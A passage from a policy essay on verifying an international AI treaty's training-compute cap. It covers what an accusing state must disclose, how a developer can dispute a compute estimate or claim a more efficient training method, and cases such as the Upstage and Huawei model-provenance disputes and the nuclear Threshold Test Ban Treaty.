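The inspectorate is also the only body that could make the comparison properly. Under Article IV, it keeps information about declared runs to itself unless it concludes that a run violates the treaty. In the invented case, the requesting state could see that its estimate exceeded the cap but wouldn't know what the developer had declared. The inspectorate would know both figures and could also review the other declared models. Scher and colleagues expect it to learn from such reviews what capabilities each level of compute can produce. Within a few years it might have better reference models than any government, at least up to the cap. Above the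 cap, it would have to extrapolate or rely on older models.

A request may also win more support if it rests on a neutral body's finding. When the 45 states questioned Russia about Navalny's poisoning, the OPCW had already confirmed the nerve agent. Only six states joined Germany in asking Russia about the alleged use of riot control agents in Ukraine, and the OPCW had drawn no conclusion about that allegation. Chalmers and Wingo suggest the confirmation may explain the difference, though two cases with different politics can't prove it.

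Automatic requests would sometimes go to honest developers. Suppose the inspectorate sends a request whenever a declared figure lies below the whole 95% range of its estimate, as in the invented case. If the ranges are accurate, an honest developer has a 2.5% chance of receiving one. With 400 declared models a year, about ten requests would be mistaken. The inspectorate could handle ten, and requests sent by rule would be less insulting. The number would rise if the reference models fell behind current methods, so the inspectorate would have to keep the reference models up to date.

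States should keep their own right to make requests. The Council appoints the Director-General and can remove him or her by a two-thirds vote, so an inspectorate might hesitate to question a powerful member.

### What the accuser has to disclose

A developer that receives only a number can do little more than deny it. To find a mistake it needs to repeat the estimate, so the request should come with:

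- the exact version of the model that the accuser tested, identified by a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file
- the estimate and its range, with the method for calculating both
- the reference models, with the compute assumed for each and their scores
- the test code, including questions, prompts, settings and scoring rules, and the accused model's answers

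The reference models matter most, because if the accuser has overstated the compute of all of them by a factor of two, its estimate for the accused model will also be doubled, and the developer could not discover the error from its own records.

Article XI doesn't require the accuser to disclose anything beyond its concern. A dispute under the Biological Weapons Convention shows the risk. Before a formal meeting in 2022, Russia sent the United States documents to support its allegations about laboratories in Ukraine. Washington complained that they were too blurred to read and asked for better copies. Russia instead called the meeting, during which it submitted 23 working papers, 13 of them variations on its original questions, as Chalmers and Wingo recount. Under an AI agreement, the deadline should start only when the responding state has files it can open and code that runs.

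A specific accusation is easier to answer. In 1997 Cuba claimed that an American aircraft had released crop pests over the island, and identified the flight and type of aircraft. The United States produced the flight manifest and the aircraft's specifications to show that its spray tanks would have been full of fuel. The meeting held to consider the claim reached no firm conclusion, but North Korea was the only state to find a violation.

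The accuser may have three legitimate reasons for withholding some of its evidence. If it hands over its test questions, other developers can train on them and make the test unreliable in future. Its best reference models may belong to its own companies, which don't want rivals to know how much compute they used. And it may have learned about the model from a spy or an informant, whom disclosure could expose.

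A state can disclose how it tested a model while keeping secret why it decided to test it. During the negotiations for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, some governments wanted to bar the Executive Council from using evidence from national intelligence when it considered an inspection, but the treaty allows such evidence. States that can't examine this evidence may not trust it, though, so a compute finding should have enough support without it.

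The accuser could protect its test questions by writing a new set for each case, disclosing it and then retiring it. If its reference models are secret, it could give the details to the inspectorate alone, which would repeat the estimate and tell the accused whether it got the same result. But the accused would then have to trust the inspectorate's work on the point where mistakes are most likely. A fairer rule would let the accuser use secret models as supporting evidence but require an estimate from models that both sides can examine, even if that estimate has a wider range. The accuser should also deposit fingerprints of all its files with the inspectorate on the day of the request, so that it can't swap tests or reference models unnoticed after reading the answer.

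### A request for the invented case

In the invented case, the requesting state attaches the files listed above to its estimate of 3 × 10^24 FLOP and asks the responding state to answer five questions within ten days:

1. Which training runs produced the released weights, and in which declarations did you report them?
2. How many tokens did the model process in each stage of training, and how did you convert them into FLOP?
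3. Did training start from random values or from an existing model? If there was an existing model, which one was it, and how much compute had gone into it?
4. Did the training data include text generated by other models? If so, which models, and roughly how many tokens?
5. Do you dispute the estimate? If you do, where is the error? If you don't, what explains the model's performance, and which records would show it?

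The developer should have the answers to the first four on file or be able to compile them from its logs. The fifth takes more work, but its engineers can repeat the measurement on their own model if they have the test code. Verifying the answers may take longer than ten days.

None of the questions assumes that the developer cheated. A developer that had hidden a second run would have to lie in answer to the first question. A lie about particular runs is easier to disprove later than a general denial, especially because the draft treaty protects employees who report violations to the inspectorate.

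The request should also oblige the responding state to preserve the records. Britain's 2003 account mentions doubts that nobody could settle because "accurate information about past activities is no longer available". The duty should cover the training code, logs, data and checkpoints for this model, and the schedules that show what else the developer's chips were doing at the time, which might reveal an undeclared run. By the 36-hour deadline for acknowledgement in Article XI, the state could confirm that the developer had stopped all routine deletion and lodge a commitment for each file. A commitment is a fingerprint deposited on a known date, used to prove later that nobody has changed the file since.

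Preserving the files would take little storage. At 2 bytes per weight, one copy of the model's 30 billion weights takes up 60 gigabytes, so 100 checkpoints need 6 terabytes. The 4 trillion tokens of training data, at 4 bytes each, need another 16 terabytes. But a commitment can't prove that a file was genuine when the developer lodged it. A dishonest developer would have 36 hours to forge a log, and longer if it had expected the accusation.

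The responding state also needs protection for what it discloses. Article X requires the inspectorate to guard commercial and state secrets, but the draft sets no such rule for the requesting state, whose own companies may compete with the accused developer. The problem is worse in the version by Scher and colleagues, where the technical body must pass everything it receives to Washington and Beijing. If a Chinese developer explained its training method to the inspectors, the American government would receive that explanation too.

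The request should promise that the requesting state will use the answer only to judge compliance with the agreement, that only named officials will read it, and that they won't pass it to any company. The most sensitive parts could go to the inspectorate, which would tell the requesting state only whether they support the explanation. A promise may not be enough. When Russia answered the questions about Navalny, it circulated previously confidential correspondence with other governments. The draft already treats exposing a whistleblower's identity as a violation that the Council can punish, and the same penalty could apply to leaking a developer's secrets.

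These limits should leave the inspectorate free to pursue any violation that an answer reveals, and the request should warn the responding state that it may do so. A developer that credits its model's performance to a better training method may be admitting to research that Article VIII of the draft restricts. A promise to ignore such admissions would encourage frank answers, but it would also let a developer escape the compute charge by confessing to research that no longer carried a penalty.

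## Answering that the measurement is wrong

The last question in the request is whether the responding state disputes the estimate and, if so, where the error is. To dispute the figure, the state has to name a mistake and show how much that mistake raised the estimate. It can do this for most mistakes using only the released model, so the accuser and the inspectorate can repeat the check on the same weights, and the developer doesn't have to open a data centre or explain its training method.

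No developer is publicly known to have faced a finding of excess training compute, but some have had to answer an analysis of their models' weights, including Huawei in July 2025 and the South Korean company Upstage in January 2026. These two disputes were about where the weights came from, not how much compute the developer had used. They are still useful here because in both, the two sides argued over whether the accuser's number was unusual.

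### Solar Open and the 96.8% similarity

Upstage built Solar Open 100B for a government competition whose entrants had to train their models from scratch. On 1 January Ko Suk-hyun, head of Sionic AI, another Korean company, claimed that the model was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from China's Zhipu AI. His evidence, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, was a 96.8% similarity between the two models' LayerNorm parameters, a small group of weights that rescale the signals passing through each layer.

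Upstage responded the next day with a session for about 70 people from industry and government, which it streamed on YouTube. Digital Today reports that the company showed training logs and checkpoints, and argued that independent models naturally score high on Ko's measure.

The argument is easy to verify. Ko had used cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers, a and b, point in the same direction:

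$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}$$

LayerNorm parameters usually start at 1 and mostly stay positive, so any two lists of them point in roughly the same direction. If two unrelated lists each have mean m and standard deviation s, their cosine similarity is about m²/(m² + s²). With a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, that is 0.96.

Subtracting each list's mean first removes this effect. The result is the Pearson correlation, which is close to 0 for unrelated lists. Upstage said at its session that the patterns no longer matched on this measure, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations*. Ko's own company then ran the comparison again with two more models, and Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* gives these values for the most similar layer of each pair:

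| Pair | Known relationship | Cosine similarity | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air | In dispute | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Solar Open and Microsoft's Phi | None | 0.99 | 0.01 to 0.02 |
| GLM-4.5-Air and Microsoft's Phi | None | 0.99 | 0.01 to 0.02 |
| GLM-4.5-Air and INTELLECT-3 | INTELLECT-3 is a fine-tuned GLM | about 1 | about 1 |

Ko could have found this out before he accused anyone, because all four models are public. Venture Square's *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends* reports that he apologised within about two days and accepted that cosine similarity of these values can't establish that two models share weights. People outside both companies had reached similar conclusions. Kevin Ko, a machine learning researcher at Kakao, posted that Solar Open did not derive from GLM, and Lim Sung-bin, a statistician at Korea University, told reporters that cosine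 similarity alone cannot decide a plagiarism case.

In its defence, Upstage noted that LayerNorm makes up only about 0.0004% of the model, which is a fair criticism of how little Ko had examined. But it also said that the other 99.9996% was completely different from other models, which doesn't follow. (KoreaTechDesk describes the 0.0004% as the share of parameters that matched, which is a different claim.) Sionic AI says, more carefully, that LayerNorm values alone can't settle the question in either direction.

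Ko fell back on a second claim, that Upstage had reused most of GLM's training code. Upstage replied that the code isn't public. The two designs are certainly similar. Upstage's *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) says the company kept its expert configuration close to those of GLM-4.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but a model can share another's design and still be trained independently.

The competition's organisers then considered more than one number. Ten outside specialists reviewed the teams' technical reports and training logs, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026), and Upstage advanced. It passed a second evaluation in August.

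Another entrant, Naver Cloud, did not pass the ministry's evaluation. Developers had compared its vision encoder, the part of the model that processes images, with one from Alibaba's Qwen models. *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model* (Lee, 2026) reports that they found a cosine similarity of 99.51% and a Pearson correlation of at least 98.98%. Naver admitted the reuse and defended it as sound engineering. Pearson correlation, which had cleared Solar Open of Ko's charge, thus also helped detect a real case of reuse. *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (Asia Business Daily, 2026) reports that Naver sent the ministry an explanation only after the evaluation had begun, and that officials disregarded it.

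### Pangu Pro MoE and the 0.927 correlation

The accusation against Huawei was better prepared. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI claimed that Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE derived from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, measured how much the weights vary within each layer's attention matrices, the parts of a model that relate words to one another. This gave a curve across the layers for each of four kinds of matrix. The two models' curves correlated at between 0.867 and 0.973, with an average of 0.927.

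Unlike Ko, the group had made comparisons across twelve models. Most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7, and models with a documented common origin had nearly identical curves. One of these was a Qwen model that Alibaba had converted from a dense design to a mixture of experts, the same kind of conversion the group accused Huawei of making.

Still, twelve models make only 66 pairs, and several of the models came from the same developer. Those pairs are enough to show that a score of 0.927 is unusual, but not how often unrelated models reach it. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) later tried the same measure on a larger collection of models. Models with a shared base scored high, as HonestAGI had found. But the scores of unrelated models overlapped with those of models from the same series, which ran as high as 0.9 in HonestAGI's data. Chen and colleagues were promoting a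 rival measure, so they had a reason to look for weaknesses in this one.

Huawei's laboratory denied the charge on 5 July, a day after the group posted its paper. It said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*. It pointed to its own architecture and said it had trained the model from scratch on its Ascend chips. The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* mentions no logs, checkpoints or competing analysis from the company. HonestAGI's analysis meanwhile disappeared from GitHub, where the group had published it. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, complain that no neutral party could rerun the calculations.

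Upstage disclosed its records and explained why the accuser's measure failed, and its accuser was a named person who could concede. Huawei, whose accusers were anonymous, issued a denial that gave outsiders nothing to check. It is still unclear whether Pangu started from Qwen's weights. Huawei's silence about its records is not a confession, since a company can have commercial reasons for keeping logs private.

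Some researchers publish error rates for their tests of a model's identity. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies models from the first word or word fragment of their answers, and tests the method on 165 true claims of identity and 27,060 false ones. At the threshold where the method rejects true claims and accepts false ones at the same rate, that rate is 7.3%, which would mean nearly 2,000 false matches. *Independence Tests for Language Models* uses shuffled copies for comparison instead of a collection of unrelated models. The order of the hidden units inside a network is arbitrary, so an analyst can shuffle them to make many equally plausible copies and check whether the real pair is more alike than the shuffled ones.

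Shuffling a model's weights doesn't show how it would have performed with less training, so a compute estimator's error rate has to be measured on real models.

### Testing the estimator on models of known history

Reference models can mislead simply because they are good at different things from the accused model. Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air also illustrate this. On Korean tests of general knowledge, Solar Open averages 66.7 and GLM 52.4, by Upstage's own measurements. In English, GLM is slightly ahead, at 62.8 to 61.8. An analyst who compared Solar Open with models like GLM in Korean would probably estimate much more training compute for it than one who compared them in English.

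The accused developer can check the accuser's estimator for bias by running it on other models whose compute is known from their training records. Each model has to be left out of the reference curve when its own compute is estimated, or the curve will partly reproduce the right answer. If the estimates are too high for models with the same architecture, languages and age as the accused model, the developer has found a bias and can say how large it is.

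Estimating the average bias doesn't take many models. If the errors vary by a factor of three either way, as the range in the invented case implies, ten suitable models are enough to estimate the average bias to within a factor of about 1.4 either way, and four are enough to estimate it to within about 1.7. Showing that false accusations are rare takes more models. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool for tracing a model's origins produced no false accusations in 107 trials with real models, which is still compatible with a true rate of almost 3%. If there had been only 20 trials, also with no false accusations, the true rate could be as high as 14%.

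The accused developer shouldn't be free to choose the models, because it would pick those whose errors best support its case. A rule such as "every dense model of 10 to 100 billion parameters released in the past year with published training records" would prevent that. The accuser and the developer would also need to agree on which part of the excess counts as measurement error. If the estimator overestimates compute because the architecture gets more out of each FLOP, the developer can call that a measurement error or an efficiency gain, but it can't divide the estimate by the same factor twice.

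### The 150-kiloton limit

Arms controllers had a long dispute over an estimator of this kind. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. American analysts judged Soviet tests by the seismic waves they produced. Those give a magnitude, m, and the analysts had to convert it into a yield, Y, with a relationship of the form

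$$m = a + b\,\log(Y)$$

They needed explosions of known yield to find a and b, and the yields they knew best were from their own tests, mostly in Nevada. Some Soviet tests at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, seemed to exceed the limit. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the Soviet Union had likely violated it.

However, the two test sites have different geology. The upper mantle beneath Nevada is relatively hot and absorbs much of the seismic energy, while the older, colder rock beneath Semipalatinsk transmits it well. The same explosion therefore registers a higher magnitude at Semipalatinsk. Seismologists put the difference at roughly 0.3 to 0.4 units. With b at about 0.75, a difference of 0.35 inflates the estimated yield by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.75), or about 2.9, so a legal test of 150 kilotons would look like one of about 440. American analysts knew about the bias and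 corrected for it, but disagreed for years about how large the correction should be.

In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with observance of the limit. That August and September the two governments held a Joint Verification Experiment, with one explosion at each country's test site and scientists from both countries present. They buried a cable near the explosive and measured how fast the shock wave crushed it. This gave a yield that didn't depend on the rock between the test site and distant seismic stations, so they could compare it with the seismic estimate. The two sides also exchanged data on earlier tests. The US government mainly wanted to demonstrate its on-site method, not to clear the Soviet Union, but the experiment supplied the calibration that seismologists had lacked. The treaty entered into force in December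 1990, with new verification rules.

The United States and the Soviet Union trusted each other very little, but they settled much of a technical dispute over the yields of Soviet nuclear tests by taking measurements together. The Soviet Union could have announced its yields at any time, but the United States would have had no reason to believe the figures.

The AI equivalent would be a calibration run, in which both sides watch a model of the disputed architecture being trained with a known amount of compute. A thousand H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed would finish a 10^22 FLOP run in about seven hours. A run as large as the declared one (7.2 × 10^23 FLOP) would take about three weeks, which is too long for a ten-day deadline. The smaller run would fit, but both sides would have to assume that a bias measured at 10^22 FLOP is the same at seventy times that scale.

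### What a correction does in the invented case

If the estimator gives twice the true compute for this architecture, correcting it lowers the central estimate from 3 × 10^24 to 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and the 95% range becomes 5 × 10^23 to 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

To turn this into a probability, treat the error as normally distributed in the logarithm of compute. A 95% range of a factor of three either way then means a standard deviation of ln(3)/1.96, or 0.56. Assume also that, before the test, every value on the logarithmic scale was equally likely (a flat prior). The chance that the true figure is under the cap of 10^24 is

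$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(1) - \ln(1.5)}{0.56}\right) = \Phi(-0.72) \approx 23\%$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Before the correction it was about 2.5%.

The correction changes the estimate a lot, but it doesn't clear the developer, which is still about three times as likely to have broken the cap as to have stayed within it. The corrected estimate is about 2.1 times the declared figure, down from 4.2 times, and the developer still has to explain the remaining excess. The chance that the true figure is no higher than the declared one rises from about 0.5% to about 10%.

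The correction is itself uncertain, but this has little effect. If the bias was estimated from ten models and is known only to within a factor of 1.4, the chance of compliance goes from 23% to about 25%. A developer that asks for a better measurement may still end up worse off, because calibration could also make the estimator more precise. If the range shrank to a factor of two either way around the same centre, it would run from 7.5 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^24, just excluding the declared figure of 7.2 × 10^23, and the chance of compliance would drop to about 13%.

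### Leaked test questions

Test questions that have leaked into the training data raise a model's score without making it more capable. This can happen to careful developers. Marin, a project that documents its training runs in public, discovered late in the training of a 32-billion-parameter model that a ready-made bundle in its training data contained material from GSM8K, a widely used set of mathematics problems. Marin replaced the mathematics data for the final stage of training and reported the problem, which a less open developer might never have looked for.

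To check whether the test questions leaked, an evaluator can write new ones after the model's release and see whether its score falls. The new questions may be harder, so the reference models have to take both sets too. Only the amount by which the accused model's score falls more than theirs counts as evidence of a leak.

A very small extra fall in accuracy can matter. The 7% error that doubled the compute estimate in the earlier illustration is the difference between getting 20% of the old questions wrong and 21.4% of the new ones. Distinguishing a gap of 1.4 percentage points from chance would take more than 6,000 questions in each set, and writing that many for every case would be expensive. It may be cheaper to measure how well the models predict ordinary text published after their release, since every word is a small test. But developers often release only a version trained to hold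 conversations, and that training can make a model worse at predicting ordinary text.

A developer that uses this defence concedes that its advertised scores were too high. Few developers would make such a commercially embarrassing admission lightly.

### Longer answers

Many models can work through a problem at length before answering, and the extra computation improves their test scores. This computation happens after training, so it shouldn't count towards a cap on training compute, but a test score doesn't show how much of a model's performance comes from it and how much comes from training.

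Upstage's report lists gpt-oss-120b at both high and medium reasoning effort. On English mathematics tests, the model averages 84.8 at high effort and 70.7 at medium, although both scores come from the same weights and so from the same training run. On a curve with a slope of −0.1, the difference in error would imply about 700 times as much training compute. No sensible analyst would trust the curve that far, but one who tested the accused model at high effort and the reference models at medium would make the same mistake of attributing the effect of reasoning effort to training compute.

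The remedy is to give every model the same number of tokens for each question and one attempt, with no search engine or calculator. This can make the estimate too low for a model trained to reason at length, which does badly when the limit cuts it off halfway, so it is better to test all the models at several token limits. If the estimate for the accused model rises steeply with the limit, much of its performance probably comes from longer answers, and the accuser should rely on the estimates from short ones. Token limits don't remove the effect of reinforcement learning that taught the model to reason, but that is training, and whether it counts depends on the agreement.

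### Disputed counting

The two sides can also agree about everything that happened and still calculate different totals. The Solar Open models show how large the difference could be. The rule of thumb gives 1.44 × 10^24 FLOP for the first model, which has 12 billion active parameters and was trained on 20 trillion tokens. Upstage's *Solar Open 2 250B* describes a successor with 15 billion active parameters and about 12 trillion training tokens, for which the same rule gives 1.08 × 10^24 FLOP.

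According to the same page, the successor took 2 million chip-hours to train on Nvidia B200s. Each B200 can perform about 2.25 × 10^15 16-bit operations a second at its peak, so the chips could have performed 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 15 times the figure from the rule of thumb. Chips never run at their peak for long, and the hours may cover more than pretraining, so the gap doesn't suggest that Upstage misreported anything. But under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, a government that counted what the chips could have done would find a violation, even though the model needed only about a tenth of the cap by the rule of thumb.

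Smaller differences come from how parameters are counted. Solar Open has a vocabulary of 196,608 tokens, each represented by 4,096 numbers, so its token table holds about 0.8 billion parameters. Models often have a second table of the same size for output. Developers differ on whether they include these tables in their totals, which could change a figure of 12 billion by up to 13%. Upstage also trained on 4.5 trillion tokens of synthetic text. Generating all of it with a model that has 12 billion active parameters would have taken about another 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, and an agreement has to specify whether such compute counts.

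Anyone can settle part of this dispute by running the released model with a program that counts the operations it performs per token, including those that the rule of thumb omits for long texts. Tripling that number to allow for the backward pass gives the training compute per token. In the invented case, both sides should get about 1.8 × 10^11 FLOP. This doesn't give the number of training tokens, so if the two sides still disagree after counting operations in the same way, the developer has to explain how 4 trillion tokens were enough.

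## Answering that the training method was more efficient

A developer can accept the accuser's measurement and still deny the charge. It can say that 4 trillion tokens were enough because its method gets more out of each FLOP than the methods used to train the reference models. This answer is plausible because training methods keep improving, but a developer that cheated could give it too. The responding state therefore has to show that the developer's method was about 4.2 times as efficient as the reference methods.

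A reference curve fitted to older models overstates the compute behind newer ones. If a newer method has an efficiency gain of G, the estimate comes out too high by that factor:

$$C_{\text{estimated}} = G \times C_{\text{actual}}$$

With a gain of 4.2, a run of 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP looks like one of 3 × 10^24.

### Where the savings come from

Some savings come from the architecture, the design of the network. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) use earlier research to estimate that a mixture-of-experts design saves a factor of about 2. The model in the invented case is dense, so its developer can't claim that saving. The researchers also swapped individual components of a small transformer, the standard type of language model since 2017, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same error. Most of the changes reduced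 compute by less than a factor of two.

The optimiser is the rule for adjusting the weights after each batch of text. Inventors of new optimisers often claim that their optimisers are 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and Ma, 2025) compared ten optimisers after tuning each one carefully. The best type was 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion.

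Better data probably saves more than either. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took a public training recipe and text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on combinations of them. Over the whole period, newer text cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and newer recipes cut it by 3.7. The 2019 collection consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The makers of the 2025 collection filtered a far larger body of text with a model trained to predict which pages would be useful. But these gains are relative to 2019, and an accused developer has to show that it was more efficient than its contemporaries. Gundlach and colleagues note that most older web collections are within a factor of three of one another at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP.

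Combining these improvements saves less compute than multiplying their separate gains would predict. When Gundlach and colleagues combined all the improvements they had tested, the gain was a factor of 7.9, not the predicted 21.7. In Patel and Han's experiment, the product is 44, but their yearly figure for data and recipes together implies a gain of only about 15 over six years. A developer therefore needs to measure its method as a whole. If it credits a factor of 3 to its data and 1.7 to a better way of splitting text into tokens, it shouldn't claim a gain of 5. If these improvements overlapped as much as those Gundlach and colleagues tested, the combined gain would be about 3.

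### How many months of progress is a factor of 4.2?

Published rates of algorithmic progress offer a quick test of whether the claim is plausible. The usual figure is a threefold efficiency gain per year, from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues on pretraining between 2012 and 2023. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses it to illustrate how fast a monitoring system can fall behind, since a model that needed 10,000 H100 chips to train in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 two years later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of twofold to sixfold per year. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, guessed "maybe ~4x/year" in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

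Other estimates are much higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates about 6 times a year, with a range of 1 to 50. The highest well-known figures, 16 and 60 times a year, come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues wrote their draft agreement. Anson Ho, who worked on both the 2024 paper and the *Rosetta Stone*, now guesses 10 times a year in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, but says his guess might change from day to day.

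Recent experiments suggest slower progress. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach) estimates it at about 1.6 times a year if data and model size stay fixed.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Time to reach 4.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | 3 | 16 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Leading models, without distilled ones | 6 | 10 months |
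| Epoch AI | All training, a personal guess | 10 | 7 to 8 months |
| MIRI, median | Catching up with earlier models | 16 | 6 months |
| MIRI, weighted mean | Catching up with earlier models | 60 | 4 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Known innovations in pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | 2.1 | 23 months |
| Gundlach | Fixed data and model size | 1.6 | 37 months |
| Patel and Han | Small models, public recipes and data | 1.57 | 38 months |

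The estimates differ partly because the researchers measure different things. The MIRI post is about catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match a given score falls once some model has reached it. Developers who are catching up already know that the score is achievable, and they can learn from the earlier model's outputs. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* leaves out models known to be distilled.

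The estimates of yearly progress also depend heavily on which models are used. *Rosetta Stone* divides yearly progress by k, a number for how much capability rises with compute, and could estimate k from only three families of Meta's Llama models. The Llama 2 family gives a rate of 4 times a year and Llama 3.1 gives 20. MIRI's method depends on which model happened to reach a score first. xAI's Grok 3 was the first in the data to reach one capability level, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with much less compute, by outside estimates, although nobody had made training that much more efficient in a week. Across capability levels, the full version of the post gives rates from about 2 to 30,000 times a year, with an overall guess of 20 and an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

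Catch-up progress is the closest match for a forensic finding because both compare a new model's scores with those of older ones. But the high catch-up rates include gains from distillation and from longer reasoning when answering. Distillation is a separate defense with its own evidence, and a careful accuser will already have limited the length of the model's answers. A rate between 1.6 and 6 times a year therefore seems fairer for judging the claim that the training method itself was better.

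How much of the factor of 4.2 ordinary progress can explain depends on the age of the reference models. Suppose they are a year older than the accused model on average. If efficiency improves by a factor of 3 a year, ordinary progress explains a factor of 3, and the developer has to account for only the remaining factor of 1.4. At 1.6 a year it still has to account for a factor of 2.6, and at 6 a year nothing is left to explain. If the accuser has already adjusted its curve for the passage of time, the developer can't claim ordinary progress again and has to show that it was 4.2 times as efficient as its contemporaries.

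Some developers may be far enough ahead of the industry in training efficiency for this answer to be true. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds that below the frontier, developers' own techniques contribute as much to efficiency gains as the techniques they all share. A developer working under a cap would be building models below the frontier, so the inspectorate has to test the developer's method and can't settle the case with an industry average.

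### Testing the method on small models

Training the whole model again in front of witnesses would miss a ten-day deadline. A cheaper check is to train small models with the new method and with a standard one, and compare them:

1. The developer gives its training code, its settings and a random sample of its data to a neutral team, and lodges a commitment for each file. The inspectorate confirms that the code matches what it received before the declared run.
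2. The two sides agree on a standard method, preferably the one behind the main reference models.
3. The team tunes both methods with equal effort.
4. It trains four models with each method from random starting values, using 10^20, 10^21, 3 × 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP.
5. It gives all eight models the same tests and works out how much more compute the standard method needs for the same score.
6. It checks whether this gap is close to 4.2 and whether it grows or shrinks with size.

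The declared run used about 133 tokens per parameter. If the team keeps that ratio, the smallest models have about 350 million parameters and the largest about 3.5 billion. The four models trained with the new method take 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP, about 2% of the declared run, and the four trained with the standard method take the same amount. A thousand H100s at 40% of their peak speed would train all eight in about 20 hours.

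To measure a 4.2-fold gap directly at the largest size, the team also needs to train a standard model with 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP, which adds about 30 hours. Even with tuning and repeat runs, the work could fit into ten days if the chips and the team were ready when the request arrived.

No one is publicly known to have used this check to settle a dispute over compute. The closest example is Patel and Han's work. Their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, a thousandth of the compute of the largest runs proposed here. Patel and Han ran into several of the problems that a neutral team would face.

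Unequal tuning is the most likely source of a false gain. The developer has probably spent months finding the best settings for its own method, and it has no reason to do the same for the standard one. Wen and colleagues blame unequal tuning for many inflated claims about optimisers. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) similarly reports that proper tuning let AdamW overtake a supposedly better rival. A simple remedy is to let the accuser's experts tune the standard method within a fixed compute budget, since they want it to do well.

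The choice of standard method matters just as much. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of mixture-of-experts models can seem to improve by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, an older type of network, or not at all when compared with ordinary dense transformers. A developer could likewise show a large gain over a recipe from 2020, but that gain would be irrelevant if the accuser's reference models came out in 2025.

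The tests are harder to get right, because small models do little better than guessing on the difficult questions that an accuser would give a large one. The team would have to use easier tests, and a gain on those may not carry over to the difficult questions. In Patel and Han's experiments, a collection that included patents, computer code and legal opinions did worse than the older Reddit-based one, probably because the tests were easy questions in everyday English.

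The team also has to check the data sample for leaked test questions and large amounts of text written by a stronger model, because either would make the small models do well regardless of the method.

### Does the gain hold at full size?

The weakest point of this check is that the declared run was 72 times as large as the largest test run with the new method. The team has to extend the trend, and a small difference in the trend has a large effect on the result. The figures below are invented:

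| Pattern | 10^20 FLOP | 10^21 | 3 × 10^21 | 10^22 | Extended to 7.2 × 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady gain | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Growing gain | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| Shrinking gain | 4.2 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.1 |

At 10^22 FLOP, the growing gain and the shrinking gain are almost the same, 3.1 and 2.9. At the size of the declared run, the growing gain explains the whole excess, while the shrinking gain explains only half of it on a logarithmic scale. A team that trained models of just one size would therefore learn very little.

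All three patterns have occurred in practice. In tests by Wen and colleagues, the advantage of new optimisers shrank as models got larger. Gundlach and colleagues found that the changes they tested within the transformer gave a roughly steady gain, but that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from a factor of 7.9 at one level of performance to a factor of 29 at a better one. Extending this trend, they estimate a 352-fold gain at the compute levels of 2023. Their transformers had at most 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI describes the paper as "heroically extrapolating" across five orders of magnitude, whereas the check proposed here would extrapolate across fewer than two.

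It is less clear how gains from better data change with model size. Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection helps small models most, because large ones have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well. If they are right, a developer that credits its data for the efficiency could pass the test at 10^20 FLOP without having explained the finding about its large model.

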